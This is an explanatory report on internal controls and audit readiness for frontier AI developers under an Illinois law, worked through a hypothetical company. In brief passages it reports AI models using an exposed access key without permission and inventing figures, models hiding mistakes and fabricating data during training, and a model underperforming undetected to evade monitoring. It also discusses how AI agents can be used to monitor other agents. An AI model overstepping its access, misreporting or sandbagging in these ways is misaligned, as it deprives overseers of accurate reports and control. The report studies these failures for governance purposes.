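OpenAI has since published discovery dates for six incidents, listed in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one, a model used someone's exposed access key without permission, failed to get the figures it was looking for and invented them. OpenAI found this on 25 May 2026 and disclosed it on 16 September, 114 days later. The 72-hour rule probably wouldn't have applied, since nobody died or got hurt, but the delay shows how long disclosure can take without a deadline. OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. These targets are voluntary, but an auditor can check them once a company has put them in its framework.

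### Full and redacted versions

Fennimore keeps the full and redacted versions of each published report, with a list of what it removed, who removed it and why. The biology questions clearly qualify for redaction on public safety grounds, but embarrassment doesn't justify redacting the fact that Egret came within 2 points of the threshold. The auditor has a right to see the full version and can report a redaction that hides a bad result.

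The May text also requires risk assessment summaries to be machine-readable, so that others can check claims about a model. Fennimore should generate that file directly from its evaluation database, because retyping figures for the website will eventually introduce a mismatch with the file. When Fennimore corrects a published figure, it keeps both versions.

### Why records made at the time are worth more

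Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. Accounting Today has published a similar argument about forensic accountants, who ask for the underlying records instead of accepting management's word that it is reliable.

The main reason to write records at the time is that nobody can fit a record to an outcome they don't yet know. Fennimore put its counting policy in writing for the same reason. It set its 5-point margin on 2 August, when Egret might have scored 20% or 60%. People also forget details quickly, and two months after a test few remember whether web search was on.

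A rebuilt record can sometimes be more accurate than one made at the time. On the day of run 1 the testers might have filed 31% as a genuine score, and only later found the fault. Fennimore corrects such entries without deleting the original, as it does in its compute ledger. If the system log still exists, a job's start time or a checkpoint's hash can also be recovered as accurately in 2028 as in 2027, but system logs don't record the reasons for a decision.

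Developers will be tempted to have AI agents fill gaps in their records. An agent told to complete a year of test logs might produce convincing entries for tests that never took place. During the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, models hid mistakes and generated missing historical data, according to Asianet Newsable. A person should therefore check every rebuilt entry against its source.

Dates can be false as well, so Fennimore adds the evaluation files to the nightly hashed export it already makes of its compute records.

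### Can paperwork replace safety work?

People who test models have good reason to dislike keeping these records. There are few of them, and each hour spent on a form is an hour not spent testing. Documentation requirements also favour tests that are easy to document. A fixed set of 400 questions is easy to record, while an expert who spends a week trying to make a model misbehave may discover much more but leave disorganised notes. A company could therefore pass its audit with perfect records of weak tests. Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, worry that without high-quality standards it could become a "checkbox exercise".

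Software can do most of the record-keeping by filling in the hashes, versions, outputs and scores automatically. People have to write the plan, the review, the conclusion, the decision and any dissent, which for Egret's biology test came to about four pages and two working days. Engineers need much of this record anyway, because a team that hadn't kept its settings would find it very hard to discover that it had set up a test wrongly.

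Exploratory testing should not require a plan. Fennimore logs those sessions automatically, and testers write an entry only when they find something alarming. This is less rigorous, but testers would probably follow up fewer hunches if each one required a planning form.

The complaint about weak tests is harder to answer, because good records can't improve a bad test, though they can make its weakness visible. Each of Fennimore's files ends with a short statement from the testers on what the test couldn't show, and a reviewer who judges adequacy would read that first. In Egret's statement, the testers write that the questions cover finding mistakes in a procedure but not designing one.

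If a model underperforms on purpose, even a flawless file records its answers but proves very little about what it could do. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. Research on detecting deliberate underperformance is worth more than neater files, so Fennimore limits record-keeping to a tenth of the safety team's time. If the share rises above that, the head of safety testing removes fields from the file, starting with those that no reviewer has used in the past year.

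## Internal controls and who is responsible for them

Fennimore's file on Egret can show that staff followed the framework once, but an auditor who reads twenty good files still has to ask whether any model was released without one. An internal control, such as software that blocks a model's release until it has a signed evaluation file, applies to every model, including any that staff overlook.

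The Illinois Act requires the auditor to assess controls in detail but doesn't define the term (DLA Piper, 2026), so auditors will probably borrow a definition from accounting.

PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13* ordinarily requires auditors to test controls before relying on them to reduce other work. For example, if an auditor tries to start an unregistered training job, sees the software refuse it, and confirms that the rule stayed on all year, the auditor may need to examine only a few jobs instead of hundreds. The standard still calls for direct tests wherever the risk is significant, so a compute total close to 10^26 will get a full check however good the controls are.

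### The five components

The standard model of internal control comes from COSO, a US body that publishes guidance for companies. The US government's version is GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. Federal agencies have had to follow the current edition since fiscal year 2026, and GAO revised its audit manual to match in June 2026. Private companies can choose to adopt the Green Book.

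Both versions divide internal control into the same five components. Fennimore's unrecorded complaints model, which an engineer trained by logging in to 400 chips directly, shows what each one does:

- The control environment is the company's values, structure and accountability. The engineer's manager knew about the run and thought that recording it was the compliance team's job.
- Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong. Nobody had asked how a training job could avoid the scheduler.
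- Control activities are the procedures themselves. Fennimore had a form for new jobs, but a direct login bypassed it.
- Information and communication means getting the right facts to the people who need them. The support team didn't know that a fine-tuned Heron counted as a new model.
- Monitoring checks whether everything else works. The quarterly reconciliation found the run, but only after the team was using the result.

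GAO considers an internal control system effective only if all five components work individually and together. If Fennimore had blocked direct logins and done nothing else, the next manager would still have thought records were someone else's job.

GAO also tells managers to consider preventive controls before detective ones, because stopping a problem usually costs less than correcting it. This advice applies especially to AI, since a company can't recall a model once outsiders have downloaded its parameters.

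### Six controls for Fennimore

No law requires these six controls by name. But from 2028 Illinois will require the framework to describe how the developer reviews risks before release and which governance practices ensure that staff follow it, and a developer with no such controls would have little to describe.

| Control | Risk | Who operates it | Evidence it leaves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
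| Registration before a large job | Nobody lists or assesses a training run | Job scheduler, which the infrastructure group maintains | Ledger number on each job; log of refused jobs | Staff split the job or log in directly |
| Compute alert | A model passes a legal threshold or a promised test point unnoticed | Nightly script; the head of training has to reply | Each night's totals, alerts and replies | The parent model is missing, so the count starts at zero |
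| Separate training and scoring | People who want a launch grade the test that could stop it | Head of safety testing | Access lists; a name on each score | Both teams answer to the same boss |
| Release gate | Users get a model that skipped its tests | Deployment software and two signatories | Signed file with the checkpoint's hash; log of refusals | Staff sign an incomplete file or release the model another way |
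| Append-only storage | Someone alters or deletes awkward records | Infrastructure group, which can't delete alone | Access log; nightly hashes | False entries go in; logging stops |
| Review of public statements | The company makes a misleading safety claim | Compliance reviewer and a safety tester | A record behind each claim | Executives improvise; a true claim goes out of date |

**Registration.** The scheduler refuses any job above 70,000 chip-hours, about 10^23 operations, unless it has a ledger number. It adds up each project's jobs over 30 days, so a researcher can't avoid the limit by splitting a run into pieces. Only on-call engineers can log in to machines directly, and their access expires after 12 hours, which would have stopped the 36-day complaints run. Jobs below the limit need no approval, because researchers who had to queue for every experiment would soon find a way around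 the system.

The compute alert script sends a warning when a model's total reaches 5 × 10^25 operations and another at 7.7 × 10^25, the point where Fennimore starts treating a model as over the US threshold. The full cluster adds about 8.3 × 10^23 operations a day at 40% utilisation, so the later warning comes 28 days before the model would reach 10^26. That is long enough to schedule safety tests but probably too short to design new ones. The script writes a line every night, even when there is nothing to report, so that staff can tell if it stops working.

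The alert depends on correctly identifying the model a run started from. If an engineer enters "none" as the parent of the complaints model, the script counts 5 × 10^23 operations instead of more than 10^26 and never sends a warning. Fennimore therefore has the script read the parent's hash from the weight storage, not from the form.

**Separation of training and scoring.** GAO advises organisations to keep authority, custody and accounting apart. For a payment, one person approves it, another handles the money and a third keeps the books. For a model, the equivalent duties are approving the release, holding the checkpoint and recording the scores. Fennimore's trainers can't see the biology questions or write to the evaluation database, and its testers can't change the checkpoint. The head of safety testing reports to the chief compliance officer, not to the head of research.

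The best objection to this separation is that the people who trained a model usually know best how to get strong performance out of it. Testers working without them might record a reassuringly low score just because their instructions were poor. Fennimore lets trainers suggest better instructions in writing, but only testers can declare a run void.

A company with four engineers can't divide the work this way. GAO accepts other controls where separating duties isn't practical, so a small developer could pay an outside specialist to regrade a sample of answers.

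The release gate in the deployment software compares the checkpoint's hash with the hash in the signed evaluation file and blocks the release if they differ. Fennimore uses the same gate before wide internal use, which the framework must also cover. An urgent filter repair may have to go out within an hour, so changes that leave the checkpoint untouched can use a fast lane, with the paperwork due in two working days. Because staff under pressure will be tempted to call routine changes urgent, a compliance officer reviews every use of the fast lane each month.

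Deleting anything from append-only storage takes two people, one of them from outside the infrastructure group. Keeping records permanently can conflict with privacy law, since people in Europe can ask a company to erase their personal data. Fennimore keeps personal data in ordinary storage and puts only its hash in the permanent store, so it can erase the data without breaking the chain of records.

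**Public statements.** The reviewer marks every factual claim in a draft and looks for the record behind it. Staff reword or delete any claim without one. If the state later called a statement misleading, a dated review would be good evidence that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Executives also speak without a script, so they get a list of approved claims with expiry dates, and the reviewer reads the transcript of each interview. If Fennimore had done this earlier, someone would have corrected the conference talk that promised outside testing of every model.

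### The accountable officer and the board

The Illinois auditor must assess how the developer has designated and empowered the senior people responsible for "such implementation", which DLA Piper interprets as implementing the frontier AI framework. The wording also covers implementation by contractors, so the responsible officer needs some authority over them, including the laboratory that ran Heron's biology tests. GAO similarly says that managers remain responsible for the controls over work they give to an outside organisation.

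The choice of officer is awkward. The chief executive has the most authority but also the strongest interest in a launch. The head of safety testing understands the evidence best but would be judging their own department. Fennimore names its chief compliance officer and makes up for the job's usual weakness, which is having to ask other departments for favours. A board resolution gives the officer power to:

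- refuse to sign a release;
- order any team to produce records or repair a control by a set date;
- hire outside experts from a separate budget;
- meet the board without the chief executive present.

Only the board can dismiss the officer or cut their pay.

An auditor will want to know whether the officer has ever used the powers granted in the resolution. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest looking for documented cases where a company's framework stopped or changed a decision. A company may have had no release worth stopping, so Fennimore also records smaller cases, such as a launch delayed three days to let testers finish.

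GAO expects the board, or whatever body oversees management, to oversee the risk that managers will override controls, since managers can't credibly police themselves. Fennimore's directors get a quarterly list of overrides, overdue repairs and staff concerns. At least one director is independent and knows how model testing works. An auditor can check the minutes for questions about this list, because a board that has never asked one is probably not reading it.

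The eighth commitment of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice takes a similar approach. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must decide and document who assesses their risk controls, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

Below the board, Fennimore's safety staff run the tests. Its compliance staff keep the commitment table and confirm that each control ran. They also operate some controls themselves, such as the review of public statements, so someone else has to check those.

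### An internal audit function

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board. Listed companies and banks normally have them. No law discussed here requires AI developers to have them, though they would be useful to a developer preparing for its first outside audit. Gomez and colleagues set out four choices.

The first decision is the audit's **scope**. Model audits check, for example, whether a biology test really measures dangerous ability. They give the most direct evidence, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. System audits, which cover areas such as access controls and incident response, stay valid for longer. Governance audits look at who makes decisions and who can override them. They are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can mislead when done alone. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but hackers exploited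 known weaknesses it had not repaired. Fennimore starts with systems and governance because its six controls are in those areas and outside testers already examine its models.

For **sourcing**, the paper favors an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the systems and keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders may feel that the company is checking its own work. An engineer who moves into audit may also have to check a control they designed, so there should be a waiting period. An outside firm is quicker to set up and looks more independent, but it needs wider access to secrets and may also be selling the company advice. A developer can change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did in moving from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely internal one by 2024. Fennimore hires a head of audit and buys the rest from a firm that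 won't also be its Illinois auditor.

Deciding how often to audit is harder. Companies normally audit their riskiest areas once a year, but major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could be three releases behind. Quarterly audits would take up a lot of the safety team's time. Gomez and colleagues suggest them for the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident, along with quick reviews of six to eight weeks for unexpected problems and automatic checks where possible. They also suggest updating the audit plan during the year, which takes little more than the head of audit's time.

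The sample plan allows 100 days to audit cyber capability tests, 100 for safety filters and 80 for incident response. The total, 280 days, is more than one person works in a year. Fennimore plans only two audits for 2027, on job registration and the release gate, and keeps 30 days free for unexpected work.

How much the auditors can conclude depends on their **access**. With only policies and organisation charts, they can judge whether a control looks sensible. To find out whether staff follow it, they need interviews, incident records and logs. Gomez and colleagues recount that Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them. Model weights and security details are the most dangerous to share, so the paper suggests isolated rooms and time limits. OpenAI used limits of this kind when it let the outside evaluator Apollo Research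 inspect two models' hidden reasoning. If a company still refuses access, its internal auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

The paper rates each option as high, medium or low on cost, friction and other criteria. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, drawn largely from other industries, and a developer's own experience after a year or two should count for more.

### When executives want to release anyway

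GAO lists management override and staff collusion among the risks that no control system can eliminate. Separating duties makes both harder, but a chief executive can usually find someone willing to disable a control.

Suppose that on 8 October 2027 the test of Egret's biology filter is unfinished and the launch is four days away. Fennimore has to decide in advance whether the chief executive may override the gate in such a case. Fennimore allows overrides on strict terms. The chief executive has to give a reason in writing, the accountable officer adds an opinion, an independent director gets both the same day, and the exception expires after a week. A written override procedure can look like permission to break the rules, but a gate with no exceptions is worse, because somebody will get round it in the first real emergency and leave no record.

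The chief executive can waive only the steps that Fennimore set for itself. Once the framework duties begin in 2028, skipping a step that a developer committed to in its published framework would break Illinois law, unless the framework allows the exception. A developer should therefore decide which steps belong in the framework before publishing it.

The legal penalty alone won't restrain a determined executive. Fennimore takes in about $1.9 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is roughly half a day's revenue, and under the Act the company pays it, not the executive. In practice, restraint has to come from the board and from the officer's refusal to sign.

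Most pressure is less visible than an override. An executive can shorten the testing period, call a new model a minor version, or move a sceptical tester to another project, and the model will still pass the gate. GAO warns that excessive pressure leads staff to cut corners, and tells managers to relieve it, for example by redistributing work or adding people.

Fennimore fixes the testing period at 21 days from the final checkpoint, so a delay in training postpones the launch instead of shortening the tests. Testers' bonuses don't depend on launch dates. An auditor can check for pressure to rush testing by counting the days between the final checkpoint and the signed file for each model. If the last three models took 21, 14 and 6 days, someone should have to explain why.

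### Staff reporting channels

Staff will notice some problems that no control catches. GAO recommends separate reporting lines so that staff can go around their managers when necessary. Large developers in Illinois will be legally required to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel from 1 January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly limited the duty to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This may exclude a data centre technician who notices 400 busy chips that should be idle, or a researcher whose manager asks them to relabel a job. Fennimore opens its channel to all staff and contractors because people like these are the most likely to see a hidden run.

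The law also affects who can operate the channel. Officers and directors must see the reports and replies every quarter, except any accused of wrongdoing. If the accountable officer ran the channel, nobody could safely use it to complain about that officer. Fennimore gives the job to the head of internal audit.

The person who reported a concern is entitled to monthly updates, so the system has to allow messages in both directions without revealing that person's name. If only five people worked on a test, a detailed complaint about it will probably identify its writer, so the head of audit asks the writer to approve the wording before the directors see it.

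Illinois also bans rules and contracts that stop covered employees from reporting violations, or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, to state or federal authorities. Fennimore's lawyers should check old confidentiality and severance agreements for such clauses before January. These whistleblower rules are outside the section of the Act that the auditor checks for compliance, but an auditor assessing internal controls will probably still ask about the reporting channel. An empty log could mean that staff have nothing to report or that they are afraid to report it, so Fennimore asks them in an anonymous yearly survey whether they would use the channel.

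### Controls run by AI agents

AI developers will want AI agents to run some of these controls. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (COSO, 2026) applies COSO's five components of internal control to such systems. Its basic advice, according to Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on applying internal controls to AI*, is to treat AI output as a claim that someone has to validate. A summary by UWCISA (2026), a research centre at the University of Waterloo, adds that models can change without notice and that automation multiplies errors as well as good work.

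GAO considers automated controls more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. That is true of a fixed rule, such as the scheduler's refusal of unregistered jobs, which gives the same result every time, but a language model may give different results for the same input. Fennimore uses fixed rules for anything that can block a job or a release, and uses agents to read more text than people have time to read.

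Each quarter, one agent compares the stated purposes of 10,000 jobs with the hardware they used. A person then rechecks 200 random jobs that the agent passed. If all 200 are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200) at the 95% confidence level. That would leave up to 150 mislabelled jobs, and a single hidden training run could easily be one of them. Staff also learn little about disguised jobs from random checks, so they plant 20 false labels each quarter and count how many the agent finds. They repeat this test whenever the model behind the agent changes.

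Separation of duties applies to agents too. An agent that can start, record and approve a job has all the powers that GAO's rule is meant to divide. Two agents running on the same model shouldn't count as two approvers, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. For the same reason, Fennimore doesn't use Heron to monitor Heron Code, which it built from Heron.

If a second agent monitors the first, it also needs oversight, and Gomez and colleagues note that automated audit tools could need oversight without end. At Fennimore, a named person does the final check by reviewing a sample by hand and signing the result. Under GAO's rule on delegation, senior staff remain responsible for the outcome of tasks they delegate, so the head of training is accountable if the agent misses a training run.

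## Testing readiness before the auditor arrives

Fennimore can find out whether its controls work by assessing itself roughly as the auditor will in 2028. It starts its self-assessment on 1 September 2027, when the last controls to be introduced have been running for two months. Staff follow one item through the whole process, judge whether each control is well designed, and test whether it kept working. They also test the records themselves. They then grade the failures, fix the causes and test again.

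The Illinois Act doesn't define "internal controls," so Fennimore has to choose a standard to measure its controls against. Under GAO's manual, an auditor judges controls by the criteria managers used in their own assessment. An Illinois auditor doesn't have to follow that manual, but Fennimore picks the Green Book and records the choice before testing starts, so that the auditor has a standard to use.

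### Following one item

A walkthrough follows one real item through every person and system that handles it. Fennimore chooses an update to Heron Code that staff began using on 6 July. Two internal auditors sit with each person and ask to see the job request, the ledger entry, the evaluation file and the approval on screen. They ask to see the records because people tend to describe the official procedure when asked what they do.

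The auditors discover that the release software sends its notices to the mailbox of a compliance officer who left in May. They also find that the infrastructure group corrects the chips' utilisation figures in a spreadsheet that isn't on any list of systems. One wrong cell in it could change every total in Fennimore's ledger. The Department of Defense told its units to list such spreadsheets and protect them, for example by locking the formulas and restricting who can open them.

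After the walkthrough, staff rewrite the description of each control. The Pentagon's manual required each description to give the job title of the person who runs the control, how often it runs and what evidence it leaves, rather than copy out the policy.

### Is the control well designed?

The same manual judges design on four points, which Fennimore applies to its rule that the scheduler refuses any large job without a ledger number:

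- **Directness:** the rule acts on the risk itself, an unlisted training run.
- **Selectivity:** it ignores jobs below 70,000 chip-hours, so the auditors check how much computing those jobs use in total.
- **Manner of execution:** software applies it to every job, so nobody has to remember it.
- **Follow-up:** the scheduler logs each refusal, but nobody has the task of reading the log.

The last point is a design failure, because a researcher could be refused five times, find a way round the rule, and attract no attention. Fennimore gives the log to a compliance officer before testing anything else about the rule. There is no point in testing whether staff carry out a badly designed control every day.

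### Did it keep working?

The number of items to test depends on how often a control runs. This table uses the Department of Defense's sample sizes for manual controls.

| Control runs | Example at Fennimore | Items to test | Failures the Pentagon allowed in self-tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Review of the framework | 1 | 0 |
| Quarterly | Reconciliation of chip-hours | 2 | 0 |
| Monthly | Review of urgent releases | 3 | 0 |
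| Weekly | Removal of leavers' accounts | 10 | 1 |
| Daily | Replies to compute alerts | 30 | 3 |
| Many times a day | Completing evaluation files | 45 | 5 |

The manual warned that a real auditor would probably allow no failures at any of these sample sizes, and Fennimore allows none either. A control that fails 5 times in a sample of 45 could be failing almost one time in five across the whole year. Managers who accept that result may declare themselves ready too early, as some Pentagon units did.

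The monthly review of urgent releases has run only twice since July, so Fennimore can't finish testing it until the end of September.

Automatic controls need far fewer tests, provided the company restricts who can change the software. Fennimore submits a few jobs that the scheduler should reject and checks who can override it. For manual controls, the auditors repeat the work. A reviewer's signature on a test file shows only that someone signed it, so they regrade ten of the answers the reviewer approved and compare the marks. GAO also warns that finding no errors in the records is not evidence that a control works, since careful staff may produce error-free records without it.

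### How many files to check

Fennimore has to use a sample to test the records themselves. It produced 600 evaluation files in July and August, one for each of about 40 tests run on each of 15 checkpoints. Before drawing the sample, the auditors compare the 600 files with the cluster's job history to check that none is missing.

They then draw 59 files at random. If 5% of all the files were faulty, the chance of drawing 59 good ones in a row would be

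0.95^59 ≈ 0.049

A sample with no failures therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. GAO uses a sample of 58 for the same purpose, which gives 94.9%. It also accepts 90% confidence for many tests of controls, because auditors usually have other evidence about them. Fennimore chooses 95% because an auditor in the first year will have little other evidence.

A sample that contains failures has to be larger to support the same conclusion. The figures for 90% are GAO's.

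| Failures in the sample | Sample size for 90% confidence | Sample size for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 | 78 | 93 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 |

GAO tells auditors not to enlarge a sample after finding a failure unless they planned to. Enlarging it makes a bad set of files more likely to pass. Suppose a team finds one failure in 59 files, draws another 34, and passes the set if those are clean. If the true failure rate were 5%, allowing this second draw would raise the chance of passing from 4.9% to about 7.5%. A team that expects a failure should plan for 93 files from the start.

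A file in the sample that staff can't find counts as a failure. The auditors may replace a file only if the test didn't apply to it, for example because someone had properly cancelled the evaluation.

Even if the sample contains no faulty files, 29 of the 600 files could still be faulty, which is just under 5%. That may be tolerable for routine tests, but it is far too lax for releases. Fennimore made only four releases in the period, so it checks them all.

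### Large runs and small runs

Sampling training runs at random would be a mistake. Since April, Fennimore's ledger has gained 139 entries totaling 8 × 10^25 operations, and eight of them account for 6 × 10^25. A random sample of 59 entries would leave out any particular run 58% of the time, so the auditors would probably miss an error in the one run that determines whether the law covers a model.

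GAO suggests testing every item when there are only a few large ones, and allows auditors to combine that with a sample of the rest. Fennimore checks all eight large runs and 11 small ones that started from Heron, because the small ones inherit its total.

That leaves 120 entries. For a group this size, the Pentagon's manual suggested a sample of 44. If six of the 120 were wrong, the sample would miss all six about 6% of the time, so a clean result gives roughly 94% confidence that fewer than six are wrong. The sample can be smaller than 59 because it covers more than a third of the group.

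When a recalculated total differs from the ledger, staff have to explain the size of the difference. GAO gives the example of an auditor who expected an interest bill of $80 million and found $95 million in the books. "We borrowed more and rates went up" would explain why the bill was higher but not why it was $15 million higher. The managers had to show that higher rates added $10 million and extra borrowing $4.5 million. By the same standard, staff can't account for missing chip-hours just by saying that the cluster was busy in August.

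### Two files without a hash

Two of the 59 sampled evaluation files (3.4%) have no hash for the tested checkpoint, so nothing in them proves which model the testers examined. The rate across all the files could be as high as about 10%, or roughly 60 files.

The auditors don't have to rely on that estimate, because software can search all 600 files for an empty field, and it finds 17. Sampling makes sense only for things a person has to read.

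Next they look for the cause. The evaluation software records the hash when it loads a checkpoint from storage. On busy days, testers used a copy already on the test machine, so the software left the field blank, but it still let them close the file. The storage log shows which checkpoint staff had copied to each machine, so Fennimore can recover 13 of the 17 hashes and add them with a dated note. In the other four cases, the machine held two checkpoints at the time, and Fennimore can't tell which one was tested. One of those four files is for a cyber test that Fennimore committed in its framework to run whenever training compute doubles, so the company can't prove it kept that commitment on that occasion.

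GAO sorts such failures into three grades. A control deficiency means a control is missing, badly designed or not working properly. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve the board's attention. A material weakness is the most serious grade. The grade depends on both what happened and what could have happened.

For Fennimore, the material error would be releasing a model that hadn't passed its promised tests. The release gate should prevent that, because a blank hash can't match the model's hash. A backup like this can lower the grade only if someone has tested it, so the auditors submit three dummy releases with blank hashes, and the gate rejects all three.

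**Fennimore grades the failure as a significant deficiency.** It is more than an ordinary deficiency because the company can no longer prove that it kept one of its promises, and no gate protects the tests it runs during training. If the gate had accepted a blank hash, this would have been a material weakness even though nobody released the wrong model.

A useful check from GAO is to ask whether prudent officials who knew the same facts would agree with the grade. The auditors also have to consider failures together. Three late reviewer signatures would be minor on their own, but they affect the same files as the missing hashes, so a fourth problem with those files might justify a higher grade.

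### The corrective action plan and the retest

GAO's manual divides a finding into the rule, the facts, the cause and the effect. The Department of Defense adds the details managers need to follow up on a repair, such as the responsible official, the date and a measure of success. Fennimore's plan fits on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Every evaluation file contains the hash of the tested checkpoint |
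| Facts | 17 of 600 files from July and August have no hash; found on 7 September 2027 |
| Cause | The software skips the hash for copies already on the machine, and lets testers close the file |
| Effect | Fennimore can't prove which model it tested |
| Repair | The software calculates the hash from the copy itself and won't close a file without one |
| Owner and date | Head of safety testing, 17 September |
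| Measure | Files closed without a hash; the target is none |
| Retest | Internal audit, 1 December |

Telling testers to be more careful would have been quicker but useless, because no tester ever typed in the hash.

The retest takes place in December so that enough new files exist. The auditors try to close three files with blank hashes, search every file created since 17 September for blanks, and compare the hashes of a sample of 59 new files with the storage log. The comparison matters because the repaired software could fill every field with the wrong value. One mismatch means the repair has failed, and the owner has to look for the cause again. If the repair passes, the head of internal audit records the result in writing before closing the finding.

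### A timed retrieval drill

Sampling shows whether evidence exists, but not how long the company takes to find it. The Marine Corps failed because finding evidence took too long. The Regulatory Review has described a similar exercise, the "proof drill", in which an organisation has to produce a record of a single outcome on demand.

At nine o'clock on 14 September, the head of internal audit picks one past release at random and gives staff two working days to produce 40 items. The list includes the framework in force that day, the compute total with its sources, every test file, the approval, any dissent and the log showing which checkpoint customers received. Staff aren't told the date or the release in advance, since they would otherwise prepare only that file. No law sets a time limit, so Fennimore chose two days itself.

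In the first drill, 31 items arrive on time, four arrive late, three are the wrong version, and nobody can find two. The slowest item takes five days because only one engineer can log in to the old evaluation database, and that engineer is on holiday. Fennimore gives two more people access and repeats the drill in November with a different release, leaving out the three people who found the most items in the first drill. In the second drill, 39 items arrive on time.

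Fennimore tracks four numbers from each drill: the share of items that arrive on time, how long the slowest item takes, how many items only one person could find, and how many turned out to be wrong. It counts wrong items separately because staff in a hurry will send something that looks right. Between drills, it tracks overdue repairs and failures that come back after passing a retest. It doesn't set a target for the total number of findings, since testers could meet it by looking less hard.

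The drill can't show that the evidence is true. A well-organised file of invented test results would arrive on time.

### Who should run the tests

The Department of Defense said the tester should be competent, and should neither run the control nor report directly to the person who does. Fennimore's head of internal audit leads the testing, with a safety specialist on loan who didn't test any of the models in the sample. The head of internal audit runs the channel for staff concerns, so Fennimore has an outside firm test that.

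The same firm also runs a two-week mock audit in late September. The best reason to use outsiders is that insiders fill in gaps without noticing. A Fennimore tester who reads "usual settings" in a file knows what the settings were, while an outsider has to ask. Staff also practise answering a stranger's questions, and a junior engineer may tell an outsider about a shortcut that their manager approved.

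Mock audits are expensive, and they give one more firm access to the company's secrets. They may also test the wrong things, because the Illinois audit has no standard yet and the real auditor may see the job differently. A small team should probably spend its money on repairs first, since it doesn't need to pay an outsider to discover that there are no logs. Fennimore limits the mock audit to three areas: the compute ledger, one release from start to finish, and interviews with ten staff. The firm that runs it can't be the real auditor the following year, because it would be judging controls it had advised on.

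### The risk of writing failures down

In a self-assessment, the company lists its own failures. Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois Act, but a customer or investor suing Fennimore over something else might persuade a court to order the assessment's release.

It is also unclear whether a self-assessment would stay confidential. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, which predates the enacted Act, exempts the auditor's report and working papers from public records requests but doesn't mention a developer's own self-assessment. If Fennimore voluntarily gave its self-assessment to state officials, the document might become public unless another exemption applied, so its lawyers should check the enacted text first.

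Legal privilege generally protects communications made to get legal advice, but not the facts in them, and showing a privileged document to an auditor may end the protection. Fennimore's lawyers commission a separate memo on what the findings mean legally. The findings stay in ordinary files and describe only what the auditors saw. "17 of 600 files have no hash" is better than "we have been breaching our framework", which is a legal conclusion that the auditors aren't qualified to draw.

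Once the company knows about a failure, it also has to be more careful about what it says in public. If Fennimore announced in October that it had run every test its framework promises, it would struggle to show, after the September finding, that it had made the statement in good faith. On the day the auditors confirm a finding, the head of internal audit therefore sends it to the person who reviews public statements.

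Fennimore seems better off looking closely and putting its findings in writing, even though some lawyers would advise against it, because the auditor can find the blank hashes whether or not the company has counted them. The auditor also has to assess whether the controls catch mistakes, and a finding with a dated repair and a passed retest shows that they caught one.

Timing is another reason to test early, because a lapse that could break California's law in 2027 could break both that law and the Illinois law in 2028.

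### Declaring readiness

Fennimore's board decides on 15 December whether the company is ready. It set the criteria in June, before anyone had seen a result:

- Every commitment in the framework has an owner and a test result, or a note that nobody can test it.
- No material weakness is open, and every significant deficiency has passed its retest.
- Staff have tested each control since it last changed.
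- The last two reconciliations of chip-hours stayed within the company's limits.
- In the latest drill, at least 38 of the 40 items arrived on time and none was wrong.
- The accountable officer has signed the declaration, and the head of internal audit has given the board a separate written opinion.

The declaration gives the date from which the records are complete and lists what it leaves out, such as Heron's reconstructed file. GAO doesn't let managers call their controls effective "except for" a material weakness, and Fennimore applies the same rule to readiness. GAO also requires managers to have their own evidence for their assessment, so a developer can't wait for the auditor's results and adopt them.

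The board's decision doesn't change when the audit duty begins. If the board finds that the company isn't ready, it can still schedule the auditor's testing for later in 2028 and assign people to the weakest records first. It should also tell the auditor which records those are.

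## Choosing the auditor, giving access and answering findings

Illinois law requires an opinion from an independent outsider, so a declaration of readiness by Fennimore's board is not enough. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out that the Act creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. The Act relies on generally accepted auditing standards, none of which deals specifically with AI safety.

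A developer can fill part of the gap by naming standards in the contract. ISAE 3000 covers planning, evidence and conclusions for audits of matters other than financial accounts. Brundage and colleagues point to AEF-1 for tests of models and call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. Illinois doesn't endorse either standard by name, and neither establishes whether a framework is strict enough.

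### Who could do the work

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of firm. The ratings below come from that paper, and the last column partly applies its comments to Illinois.

| Kind of firm | Knowledge of AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling of secrets | Main difficulty in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
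| The four largest accounting firms | Low | High | High | Little knowledge of frontier models |
| AI evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | High | Low | Medium | Small staffs; may have tested the models under audit |
| AI audit firms, such as BABL AI | Medium | Medium | Low | Mostly audit companies that use AI, not those that train it |
| Security audit firms, such as NCC Group | Low | Medium | High | Less used to judging governance |
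| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Little practice in turning policies into testable steps |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High | No clear advantage over accountants |

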